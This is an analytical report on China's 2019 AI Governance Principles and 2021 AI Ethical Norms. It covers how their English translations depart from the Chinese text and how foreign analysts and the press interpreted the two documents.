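# How China's 2019 AI Governance Principles and 2021 AI Ethical Norms Were Translated and Read in English

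## What did the committee publish, and how did it reach English readers?

A committee of experts under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published two short Chinese documents on the ethics of AI, neither of which is a law. The "Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence: Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence" (the 2019 Principles) came out on 17 June 2019, and the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence" (the 2021 Norms) came out on 25 September 2021.

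Both documents grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the national AI strategy that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in 2017. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, the plan called for an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. The 2019 Principles appeared in English on the day of their release, and the 2021 Norms two days after theirs. Several translators with different employers produced the English versions, and which one a reader finds depends a good deal on where they look.

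### The committee

The committee's full name is the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会). The Ministry of Science and Technology established it, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), which introduced the 2019 Principles for DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. The notice that accompanied the Chinese text, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), instead credits the office that promotes the 2017 plan. The two accounts are compatible because that office includes representatives of 15 ministries and commissions and dates from a meeting that the Ministry held in November 2017, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

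Sources differ on the month the committee was founded. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019, while New America gives March, citing the chairman. Yang's lecture slides, *Ethical A.I. in China*, may explain the difference, because they date the chairman's appointment to 15 February and the first meeting to 26 March. The promotion office also held its yearly work conference on 15 February, so it is fairly safe to infer that the committee formally existed from February and began work in March.

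The chairman is Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. DigiChina listed six other members:

- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, of the e-commerce company JD.com
- Yin Qi, of the facial recognition company Megvii

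MERICS pointed to the two executives as evidence that companies were directly involved in documents like the 2019 Principles. In the state-run newspaper China Daily, Zhang (2019), *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, described the members as experts from universities and research institutions, without mentioning the executives. People outside the committee also contributed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting, and Yang lists him among the attendees, along with Li Meng of the Ministry.

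Xue told DigiChina's sources that the committee's job was to research policy recommendations on AI governance and find areas for international cooperation. According to the Chinese notice, the committee was also to study AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and its main work for 2019 was drafting the Principles. The drafters collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and then consulted more widely.

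### The 2019 Principles

A one-paragraph preamble, addressed to all parties involved in AI development, sets out the aims of balancing development with governance, keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, and supporting sustainable development. Eight principles follow, each a short paragraph.

1. Harmony and friendliness. AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote harmony between people and machines. Its development presupposes the security of society and respect for human rights. Developers should avoid misuse, and the committee rules out abuse and malicious use altogether.
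2. Fairness and justice. Developers should protect the interests of everyone with a stake in AI and promote equal opportunity. Better technology and better management should remove bias and discrimination at each stage, from data collection to the finished application.
3. Inclusion and sharing. AI should save resources, help industries modernise and narrow the gaps between regions. The committee also wants education for the public, help for disadvantaged groups, and competition free of data and platform monopolies.
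4. Respect for privacy. People have a right to know and a right to choose. Whoever collects, stores, processes or uses personal information should work within set limits, and people should be able to withdraw their authorisation.
5. Safety, security and controllability. The Chinese word here, *anquan*, covers both "safety" and "security". Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and in time open to audit, supervision and tracing. They should also withstand interference.
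6. Shared responsibility. Developers, users and others should obey laws, ethics and technical standards. An accountability mechanism should divide responsibility among them, and people should hear about possible risks.
7. Open collaboration. The committee encourages cooperation across disciplines and borders, and an international governance framework with broad consensus, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices" in DigiChina's translation.
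8. Agile governance. Regulators should respect the way AI develops while finding and resolving risks promptly. The principles apply over a product's whole life cycle, and research should continue into the risks of more advanced AI in the future.

Most of this is aspirational. The committee named no regulator, set no deadline and gave companies no test for compliance.

### The 2021 Norms

The committee wrote the Norms to add some detail to the 2019 Principles, and the preamble describes them as a refinement of that document. The Ministry posted the full Chinese text on its website on 26 September 2021, in a notice headed *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The text is laid out like a Chinese regulation, with 25 articles in six chapters.

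Article 3 contains six basic norms for all AI activity: advance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. The norm on control is the most concrete. It requires that people keep full decision-making power, be free to refuse an AI service, and be able to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The accountability norm makes humans ultimately responsible. The norm on ethical literacy, which has no counterpart among the eight headings of 2019, includes an instruction neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks.

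Eighteen specific requirements then apply to four kinds of activity, which Article 2 defines.

| Activity | Scope | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Management (Articles 5 to 9) | Strategy, policy, law and standards; allocation of resources; supervision | Agile governance; leading by example; correct use of power; risk prevention; inclusiveness and openness |
| Research and development (10 to 13) | Scientific research; development of technology and products | Self-discipline; data quality; safety, security and transparency; avoidance of bias |
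| Supply (14 to 17) | Production, operation and sale of products and services | Market rules; quality control; users' rights; emergency measures |
| Use (18 to 22) | Purchase, consumption and operation | Well-intentioned use; no misuse or abuse; no illegal or malicious use; prompt feedback; competence |

"Management" here mainly means the work of officials. In Article 7, the committee tells those who manage AI to define the limits of their own power and forbids them to use that power improperly against people's legal rights. The articles on supply come closest to ordinary consumer protection. Suppliers should tell users clearly that a product contains AI and offer a simple way to switch the AI mode off (Article 16). They should also prepare emergency mechanisms and plans to compensate for losses (Article 17).

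In the last chapter, Article 23 makes the committee responsible for interpreting the Norms and guiding their implementation. Article 24 allows government departments, companies, universities, research institutes and associations to write more specific norms of their own. Under Article 25, the Norms take effect on the day of publication, and the committee will revise them as circumstances require.

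### What legal force they have

Both documents are soft law, meaning published rules that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty. This is clear from the wording of the 2019 Principles, which is nearly all "should". The 2021 Norms have 25 articles, none of which provides for an inspection, a fine or a court. They are easier to mistake for a statute because they have numbered articles and a date of effect, and because in Article 20 the committee "strictly forbids" uses of AI that endanger national security or public safety. Any penalty for such uses in China would have to come from another law.

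CSET's staff also wrote, in the summary above their translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the document does not specify how the norms will be enforced and mentions no punishments. In the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, the entry for the Norms, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, has the label "Non-binding".

Documents of this kind depend on voluntary adoption for any effect they have. In an interview a year after the 2019 Principles were released, Xue said that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on them (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). Xue did not say how many companies had done so and, as the committee's chairman, had an interest in presenting the Principles as successful.

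### The routes into English

Two English versions of the 2019 Principles appeared on the day of release. China Daily published the official one, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), under the committee's name. Zeng Yi, a committee member, helped produce both the Chinese and the English text, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*. Differences between the two texts are therefore unlikely to come from ignorance of what the drafters meant. Zeng directs that centre, which belongs to the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute also reposted the official English text with a link to China Daily (Institute of Automation, Chinese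 Academy of Sciences, 2019).

DigiChina's translation came from an outside project of New America, a think tank in Washington. In the same month, the project became a joint effort with Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, as Tai and Webster (2019) announced in *DigiChina Digest*. They listed the new Principles there beside an industry pledge and the Beijing AI Principles, a separate document from May 2019. DigiChina worked from the Chinese and, unsurprisingly, didn't mention the official English version, since both came out on the same day. Stanford's site also holds a copy, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), which includes the eight principles but omits the introduction and doesn't say who sat on the committee.

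The first English version of the 2021 Norms came from Zeng's centre, as *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*. Its web address is dated 27 September 2021, two days after the Norms were published. Its standing is a little odd because Zeng was a member of the committee, yet the translation does not carry the committee's name, unlike the 2019 English text.

CSET, a Washington research centre with its own translation staff, followed with a translation in October, working from the Ministry's web page. The translation includes an exchange rate as of 12 October 2021. CSET's translators simply referred readers to DigiChina for the 2019 Principles.

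DigiChina does not seem to have translated the 2021 Norms. This matters because the Norms are supposed to refine the Principles, so readers will want to compare the two. Anyone relying on translations from outside China has to compare DigiChina's translation of the Principles with CSET's translation of the Norms, and the two teams chose different English words for the same Chinese ones. Only the versions Zeng was involved in offer some continuity from 2019 to 2021.

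English sources give the committee different names. Its Chinese name includes the word *zhuanye* (专业), "specialised" or "professional". DigiChina translated this as "Expert Committee", CSET as "Specialist Committee", Dou as "professional committee", and China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, as "Special Committee". The official English version omits the word, and the resulting "National Governance Committee" sounds much more powerful than a panel of specialists. Liu went further and called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government". The 2021 document also has several English titles, including "Code of Ethics" at China Justice Observer and "Ethics Specifications" in the technology magazine Verdict. A search for one name can easily miss pages that use another.

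Later users have mostly taken whichever English text was readily available. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces DigiChina's translation in its entry for the 2019 document, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). For the 2021 Norms, which it labels "proposed", it uses the text from Zeng's centre, in *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). This choice is odd because AGORA is a project of CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, and CSET had its own translation.

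CSET's version reached readers by other routes. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute shared it in *ITOW* with brief praise and copied CSET's summary in full, including the remark about enforcement. The OECD's catalogue repeats that summary almost word for word but uses the committee's name from the official English version.

Yang's slides mix the versions more thoroughly. They link to China Daily for the Principles and to CSET for the Norms, and they use CSET's term "Specialist Committee". But their headings for the Norms, such as "Exercise and use power correctly" and "Forbid malicious use", match the text from Zeng's centre, so a reader who followed the CSET link to check a phrase would find a different translation.

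## Where do the English versions depart from the Chinese?

Most of the differences between the translations are stylistic. A handful change the meaning, including some that involve two phrases foreign readers tend to look for, "human rights" and "meaningful human control". DigiChina's version of the 2019 Principles follows the Chinese more closely than the official English version, which in places contains ideas that the Chinese lacks.

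| Chinese (principle) | Literal sense | Official version | DigiChina | What turns on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 尊重人类权益 (1) | respect the rights and interests of humanity | "respecting human rights" | "respecting human rights" | A legal term for individual rights replaces a vaguer, collective one |
| 社会安全 (1) | security of society | "social security" | "societal security" | The official wording sounds like welfare payments |
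| 消除偏见和歧视 (2) | eliminate bias and discrimination | "eliminated as much as possible" | "eliminate" | The official version has a weaker duty |
| 开放有序竞争 (3) | open and orderly competition | "open and fair competition" | "open and orderly competition" | "Orderly" hints at state supervision; "fair" does not |
| 安全可控 (5) | safe or secure, and controllable | "Safety and Controllability" | "Secure/safe and controllable" | The official version hides a link to older technology policy |
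| 防范 (6) | guard against (illegal uses) | "strictly prohibited" | "Prevent" | The official version is stricter |
| 经济、社会及生态可持续发展 (preamble) | economic, social and ecological sustainable development | adds "UN sustainable development goals" | "economically, socially, and ecologically sustainable development" | The UN is absent from the Chinese |
| 人类命运共同体 (preamble) | community of common destiny for humanity | "human community with a shared future" | "community of common destiny for humanity" | Tone only |
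| 有利于人类 (8) | beneficial to humans | "beneficial for human society" | "beneficial to society" | Little, and the translators may have had a different Chinese text |

For the 2021 Norms, the main English versions are those from Zeng Yi's centre and CSET.

| Chinese (article) | Literal sense | English versions | What turns on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人类控制之下 (3) | under human control | Zeng's centre: "under meaningful human control"; CSET: "under human control" | "Meaningful" imports a standard from another debate |
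| 中止 (3) | suspend | Zeng's centre: "suspend"; CSET: "terminate" | A right to pause becomes a right to shut down |
| 最终责任主体 (3) | party ultimately responsible | Zeng's centre: "ultimate liable subjects"; CSET: "ultimately responsible entities" | "Liable" suggests legal liability |
| 安全 (1) | safety or security | Zeng's centre: "safety and security"; CSET: "security" | CSET's wording is narrower |
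| 自我审查 (10) | self-review | Zeng's centre: "self-censorship" | An ethics check sounds like suppression of speech |

### "Human rights" in the 2019 Principles

The committee did not use *renquan* (人权), the usual Chinese term for human rights, in 2019. Principle 1 instead has *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), which combines *renlei*, "humanity", with *quanyi*, a common legal word for "rights and interests". Both English versions translate *quanyi* as "rights and interests" in Principle 2, where the committee asks developers to protect stakeholders. Translating it the same way in Principle 1 would have given "the rights and interests of humanity".

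Human rights belong to each person, who can assert them against a government, and international treaties list them. The rights and interests of humanity, by contrast, are collective. No treaty defines them, and a government could cite them as a reason to override an individual. Anyone who draws conclusions from the phrase "human rights" in the 2019 Principles, as MERICS did, is relying on the wording of the translations.

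A later official translation supports the literal reading. The Chinese text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in October 2023, repeats the 2019 clause on the security of society and *renlei quanyi* word for word. This time the official English translates *renlei quanyi* as "the rights and interests of humanity", and the United Nations circulated that wording to its members.

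The Chinese text contains a commitment to human rights only from 2021, when the committee wrote *renquan* in Article 3 of the Norms, next to the "fundamental interests" of humanity. There are still reasons to use "human rights" in translating the 2019 Principles. Two teams arrived at it on the same day, which suggests that it is a natural way to put the phrase into English. The committee also published it under its own name and later used *renquan*, so the drafters evidently had no objection to the term.

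DigiChina's translation of Principle 6 mistakenly introduces a second human right. The committee wrote that people have a right to know when others apply AI, which DigiChina translated as "the human right to know". The official version avoids this error by specifying that users and other stakeholders should be told about the risks, but it adds that they should be told "in advance".

### What the official version adds and leaves out

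Principle 2 may say "as much as possible" because nobody knows how to remove every bias from a system that learns from human data, though the phrase looks like an escape clause. The committee later softened the Chinese too, asking developers in Article 13 of the 2021 Norms to "strive" for fairness and non-discrimination.

The official English is also stricter than the Chinese in places. In the Chinese, the committee "opposes" the theft and leaking of personal information (Principle 4) and wants people to "guard against" illegal uses of AI (Principle 6). The official English has "strictly prohibited" in both places. The Chinese of Principle 1 is stricter about abuse and malicious use than about misuse, whereas the official English applies "prevent" and "all means" to all three. Anyone who argues that the committee watered down the document for foreigners would have to explain these passages.

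The additions share the vocabulary of international organisations. Besides the UN goals, the official English version of Principle 8 calls for "adaptive and inclusive" governance and engagement with multiple stakeholders, neither of which is in the Chinese of that principle. The official version also omits the word "orderly" (有序), which occurs twice in the Chinese, so competition is "fair" in Principle 3 and the development of AI is "healthy" in Principle 8. DigiChina kept "orderly" both times.

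Principle 7 lost more in translation. In Chinese, the committee wants countries to respect one another's principles and practices of AI *governance*, and to form an international framework together with "standards and norms". The official English version refers to principles and practices of AI *development* and omits the standards and norms. Anyone who read only this version would miss a piece of evidence about China's ambitions in international standard-setting.

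"Common destiny" and "shared future" both translate the Chinese leadership's slogan for the international order it wants. The DigiChina and CSET translations use "common destiny", which is closer to the Chinese word *mingyun* ("fate" or "destiny"). Chinese bodies writing in English prefer "shared future", as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs did in 2023. The choice doesn't alter the meaning, but a reader who doesn't recognise the slogan may take either version for a general expression of goodwill.

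Principle 8 ends by saying that AI should always develop in a direction "beneficial to humans" (人类) in the copy of the Chinese text hosted by Sun Yat-sen University, but both English versions have "society". Two teams are unlikely to have made the same change independently, so they may have worked from a Chinese text that had *shehui* (社会), "society". Checking the Ministry of Science and Technology's original posting would settle this. Without that check, the difference is weak evidence that either team changed the meaning.

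### Control, suspension and self-review in the 2021 Norms

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means that a human must understand a decision and be able to influence it, not merely approve what a machine proposes. In the Norms, the committee wrote only that AI should always be under human control. Adding "meaningful" could make the norm stricter, because token supervision would no longer satisfy it, or looser, because people could dispute how much control is enough. The 2023 Initiative also repeats this clause word for word, and its official English has only "under human control". The word is therefore best read as an addition by Zeng's centre, not as reliable evidence that the committee adopted a standard from arms control.

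CSET's "terminate" is probably a mistake. The Chinese words 中止 (to stop partway) and 终止 (to end) are both pronounced *zhongzhi*. The committee used the first, which Zeng's centre correctly translated as "suspend". The practical difference is modest, since a person could stop the system at any time under either wording, but it would matter to someone who cited Article 3 as support for a right to shut an AI system down permanently.

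"Self-censorship" is a worse mistake, even though 自我审查 does have that meaning in other settings. *Shencha* (审查) can mean review, inspection or censorship. The committee uses it in Article 10 to ask researchers to build ethics into their work, check themselves and refuse unethical projects, so "self-review" is the obvious sense. Zeng's centre translated the same word as "review" in Article 13's "ethics review". Translators of later Chinese rules have also used "review" for ethics procedures, for example in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. English readers who already expect censorship from a Chinese document have little reason to doubt the word in Article 10.

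A similar mistake in a summary obscures a limit on officials. Article 7 concerns the correct use of power (权力), but China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021) lists it as the correct "exercise and use of rights". The Chinese words for "power" and "rights" sound the same and share their first character. The article's heading uses only that shared character for the term, but the body makes clear that the committee meant power.

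The different titles matter less. *Guifan* (规范) can mean a norm, a code or a technical specification, and the word doesn't show whether a document is binding. "Code of Ethics" and "Ethics Specifications" just sound firmer than "Norms". CSET used a softer label, "AI Ethical Guidelines", when it introduced its own translation in its newsletter. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the chapter on management "Management Standards", which could suggest technical requirements for companies. In the same commentary, the institute asked for an explanation of "ultimate responsible subject". In Chinese legal language, a "subject" (主体) is a party that can hold rights and duties, so CSET's "entities" is easier to understand.

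### *Anquan*: safety, security or both

*Anquan* means both safety and security, which English speakers usually separate. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety concerns harm in general, while security often implies an adversary. Article 20 of the 2021 Norms uses *anquan* three times in one clause, in the phrases for national security, public safety and safety in production (which concerns industrial accidents).

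Context shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security" in some passages, but the choice is much harder when the word describes an AI system, and the translators handled it differently. The official version of the 2019 Principles uses "safety" wherever the subject is AI. DigiChina used "safe/secure" in the preamble and "secure/safe" in the heading of Principle 5, but only "security" for the assessments that principle calls for. It gave no reason for the change.

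Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, translates 人工智能安全 as "AI safety/security" where the Chinese term is ambiguous. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse. It defines AI security as preventing others from attacking or compromising the AI system itself, for instance by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). It also notes that some topics, including the robustness of advanced systems to attack, belong under both headings.

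Principle 5 falls into this overlap between safety and security. Transparency and reliability are mostly safety concerns, while resistance to interference may involve an attacker. "Safety/security" is therefore the most accurate translation, though a clumsy one. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024) also uses the slash only for ambiguous cases. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, used "safety/security" in the title of a recent translation, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

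Even "safety/security", with the slash, can't convey everything that *anquan* may include. According to Sheehan, it can extend to "content security", meaning control over politically sensitive material. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations" meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic or social rights. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The committee did not say in the 2019 Principles what its assessments should cover, and Principle 5 does not mention content. But a reader of "AI safety assessment" in the official version would not guess that the assessments might cover it.

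The Chinese government has not settled on one English word either. The 2023 Initiative calls for AI that is more "secure, reliable, controllable", while the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) uses "safety" in a very similar list.

### Where "secure and controllable" comes from

Foreign technology companies knew the phrase that heads Principle 5, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), as "secure and controllable" long before 2019. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) reports that the phrase had been in use for at least five years by 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance increased Chinese worries about dependence on American equipment. At that time, "controllable" was largely about who controlled the technology that Chinese networks ran on.

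The phrase entered banking rules in 2014. KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) identifies two circulars from the banking regulator on the use of "secure and controllable IT". The China Project describes what the rules demanded:

- Chinese ownership of the intellectual property in certain hardware and software
- a "controllable" supply chain
- encryption that the Chinese government had certified
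- research and service centres in China
- deposit of source code with the regulator

The United States questioned these rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2015, and the Chinese government soon announced that it would suspend them. But the phrase appeared again in draft insurance rules later that year. In *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016), the US-China Business Council complained that officials were promoting domestic products under this ambiguous label. In February 2017, the internet regulator made "security and controllability" the basic test in its draft rules for reviewing IT products.

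Principle 5 seems to use "secure/safe and controllable" in a technical sense, not to favour Chinese suppliers. It contains nothing about ownership, source code or supply chains. Other AI documents of the time also gave the phrase a technical meaning. In a draft pledge from May 2019, which New America also translated, China's AI industry alliance explained it partly as the ability of humans to supervise a system and promptly take it over.

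The phrase does have political associations, though. New America commented that it helped the industry pledge "mesh with broader trends in Chinese digital governance". The preamble to the 2019 Principles also has a related formula, "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", which senior Party leaders had used for years. Sheehan judged that the context in which the leaders used it suggested national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems. Most plausibly, the committee took a politically established phrase and used it to set out engineering requirements.

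The Chinese term 安全 (*anquan*) can mean both "safety" and "security", but only DigiChina's version shows English readers both meanings. "Safety and Controllability", in the official version, sounds purely technical. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019), in China Daily, also uses "safe", quoting the aim of "safe, controllable and responsible use".

### How much weight an official translation can bear

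The official English version came from the committee itself, so where it differs from the Chinese, the difference may show what the committee wanted foreigners to read. The UN goals, the multiple stakeholders and the "fair" competition all make the Principles look more like documents from international organisations. Because an official translation is also a public statement, a foreign government can quote "respecting human rights" back to the committee, and the committee would find it awkward to reply that the Chinese is vaguer.

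But the version also contains plain mistakes, so it is risky to assume that every word was deliberate. It has "juggling" personal data for tampering with it, "evil use" for malicious use, and "muti-stakeholders" for "multi-stakeholders". "Social security" is probably another mistake. The translation of *renlei quanyi* changed between 2019 and 2023 although the Chinese did not, so an official choice in one document is a poor guide to the next. Most importantly, Chinese companies and officials follow the Chinese text, so a developer in Shenzhen would not have seen "as much as possible", whatever message it was meant to send to foreigners.

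DigiChina's translation is the better guide to what the committee told its Chinese audience, while the official translation is the better guide to what it told everyone else. Comparing the two reveals most of the departures, including the UN goals and the missing standards. Readers need the Chinese text to spot the departure over "human rights", because the phrase appears in both translations.

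## How did analysts and journalists interpret the documents?

Most English-language commentators correctly read the two documents as statements of intent without legal force. MERICS warned European readers not to read liberal values into the 2019 Principles. Journalists presented the 2021 Norms as China's first AI ethics document and sometimes as regulation. The Chinese government has since made ethics reviews compulsory for some AI research, so it is now possible to test the early doubts about enforcement.

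### Ding: which principles "have teeth"?

In 2020 an interviewer for KAS, a German political foundation, asked Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter whether anyone in China implements and enforces AI ethics principles. Ding replied that many such documents, in China and elsewhere, are "aspirational" and would not become law. He had said earlier in the interview that everybody seemed to have a set of principles by then, and that it was tricky to work out which of them "have teeth".

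These remarks were not about the committee's documents. Ding mentioned principles from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which published the Beijing AI Principles, and from the company Megvii. The government documents Ding named were the 2017 plan and some white papers on standards. The 2019 Principles were about a year old and did not come up, and the 2021 Norms did not exist yet.

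Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, follows the same pattern. Issue 52 covered the Beijing AI Principles, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Ding does not seem to have analysed either of the committee's documents there, though another issue may well mention them in passing. Anyone who cites Ding on the 2019 Principles is therefore applying a general remark to a specific document.

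The remark fits because the committee assigned nobody to enforce the Principles. Ding's own example of implementation came from privacy law. A professor had sued a wildlife park for making facial recognition the only way to get in, and MERICS reported that the professor later won. The complaint is close to the right to choose in Principle 4, but the professor had to go to court to get any remedy.

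### MERICS: a warning about vocabulary

A June 2021 MERICS report addressed the 2019 Principles directly, calling them the "most official formulation" of China's approach to AI ethics so far. This was reasonable, because the Beijing AI Principles came from a research institute, the other well-known text came from an industry alliance, and the State Council's 2017 plan had only promised that ethical norms would follow. The description went out of date within about three months, when the committee published the Norms. "Official" also refers only to who published the Principles, not to whether they were binding.

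The report then warned against taking three of the document's terms at face value:

- "Human rights" did not mean that the drafters endorsed liberal democratic values.
- "Societal security" implied stability, with collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, ahead of individual freedom.
- "Harmony" between humans and machines might be a way of preparing society for more monitoring by AI.

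The warning rests on MERICS's argument that China's leaders treat national security and stability as the highest collective goods, above privacy, transparency and individual rights, and that the party-state claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective. On this view, a government can sincerely want AI that doesn't harm the majority while using AI against a minority it regards as a threat. MERICS thought the same priorities explained China's data protection rules, which restrict companies but leave the government almost free to collect data for policing.

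MERICS cited evidence about surveillance. It wrote that the authorities were holding at least one million Muslims in camps in Xinjiang, where AI played a big role in surveillance, although people still decided whom to designate as a terrorist. Several video surveillance projects elsewhere in China required software that could detect Uighurs. MERICS also linked Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk to software for tracking minorities, and said iFlytek had supplied speech recognition that helped police monitor minority languages.

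The texts partly support MERICS's warning. MERICS could have made a stronger case on "human rights", since the Chinese phrase in 2019 was closer to "the rights and interests of humanity". Its reading of "societal security" is harder to support. The committee named the security of society and respect for rights together in Principle 1 as preconditions for AI development, and ranked neither above the other. MERICS based its ranking of security above rights on Party doctrine and the government's actions. The 2021 Norms, published after the report, offer some textual support. In Article 3, the committee asked everyone to give priority to the public interest, in the same paragraph as the reference to human rights. It also told officials in Article 7 to protect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, which points the other way, but it provided no means of enforcing this.

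MERICS tentatively read "harmony" as part of a plan to get the public used to surveillance, which is the weakest of the interpretations. The same report traces the idea to principles that Zeng Yi, who sat on the committee, based on Chinese philosophy, and that is a simpler explanation for the word.

Evidence about Xinjiang shows how little protection the Principles offered against the state, though it can't show what the drafters meant. Megvii, which had an executive on the committee, directly links the Principles to Xinjiang. The company had set up its own AI ethics committee, but one of the listed international members said he had never joined.

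Readers can also take this kind of suspicion too far. *AI Ethics and Governance in China*, an essay on the move from principles to practice, calls the outrage at Chinese surveillance justified but argues that it has made foreigners doubt that China's ethical and political tradition could produce responsible AI at all. The essay also argues that China's efforts to govern AI remain poorly understood abroad.

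### The press in 2021

In *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, a South China Morning Post report, Shen called the Norms China's first set of ethical guidelines for AI. Later in the report, Shen mentioned that the same committee had published guiding principles in June 2019, which Shen described as much shorter and broader. The claim to be first therefore holds only if "guidelines" are more detailed than "principles". A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that China had published nothing on the subject before.

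In the same article, MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati drew this distinction more carefully, calling the Norms the government's "first specification" on AI ethics, after "high-level principles". The comparison is fair, since the Norms have 25 articles and the Principles have only eight short paragraphs. But "specification" may lead readers to expect requirements that someone could check, and few of the articles are that precise. One of the exceptions is Article 16, which includes a duty to tell users that a product contains AI.

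Arcesati also said that China was "opting for a heavy-handed model", in which the state thinks seriously about long-term change, "from social alienation to existential risks". This was a perceptive comment on the direction of Chinese policy, but it doesn't describe the Norms very well, because the committee relied on self-discipline and, as CSET noted, did not provide for enforcement.

The Norms don't mention existential risk either. Article 8 comes closest, calling for risk monitoring, early warning and "bottom-line thinking". According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), leading Chinese experts later used this last phrase, which resembles the EU's precautionary principle, when discussing the risks of advanced AI. The committee's clearest reference to more advanced AI is in the eighth of the 2019 Principles.

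Shen and Verdict both linked the Norms to the government's campaign to control large technology companies. The timing made this plausible, and Article 14 bars companies from using data and platform monopolies to disrupt competition. However, the committee had already opposed such monopolies in June 2019, in Principle 3, so the wording alone is poor evidence that the campaign shaped the Norms.

Verdict described the Norms as the "first of its kind in China" and, at one point, as "AI-related regulations". The word "rulebook" appears only in the article's web address. Verdict also discussed the Personal Information Protection Law, a statute that took effect in November 2021, without explaining that the law and the Norms had different legal standing. It correctly reported that the Norms were already in force.

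Biometric Update's *Has China beat the West to detailed AI governance rules?* was more sceptical. Its writer couldn't find the document, so the article relied on other outlets' reports and speculated that the government had removed the document from public view. The Ministry had posted it on its website. The article was right to judge from the coverage alone that the rules "still feel conceptual" and to doubt that they had the force of law. It also guessed that they probably applied only to non-government systems, given China's surveillance network. The text contradicts this guess, because the chapter on management is mainly about officials, though officials may not follow it in practice.

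Five years later, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) repeated the claim to be first, this time about new rules for ethics review. Zhu's text is more careful than the headline, calling the rules the country's "first dedicated regulations". Xinhua, the state news agency, used the softer word "guideline" in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). An English reader could therefore have seen the word "regulations" used for the voluntary Norms and "guideline" for the compulsory reviews.

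### "Proposed" or in force?

The AGORA database labels the Norms "proposed" and not "enacted or otherwise finalized". This is wrong, as Article 25, which sets the date of effect and appears on the same page, shows that the text was final. The entry's summary is marked as awaiting review by a second editor, so this may be a mistake that nobody has caught yet.

AGORA is a database built around legislation, with no obvious category for a finished document that was never meant to be law. It labels the Norms "proposed", perhaps to signal that they aren't binding, but it doesn't apply its labels consistently. It labels the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 "enacted", although that is a diplomatic statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and wasn't enacted in the usual sense either. The OECD's label for the Norms, "non-binding", is much better. AGORA also describes the Norms as applying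 primarily to the private sector, which underplays their chapter on management.

### Concordia AI and Carnegie

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023. The executive summary mentions neither of the committee's documents. It discusses the algorithm registry, security reviews and the new ethics review system, and describes the principles that Chinese AI labs had issued since 2018 as "fairly general". The slides of the May 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, don't name the documents either, although a separate appendix to the report lists governance documents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reviewed developments in 2024 and treated science and technology ethics as one layer of domestic governance, alongside regulations, standards and local policy. A further edition of the main report came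 out in July 2026.

This omission is only weak evidence that the documents were unimportant, because Concordia AI focuses on the risks of the most capable models and the committee wrote both texts before ChatGPT existed.

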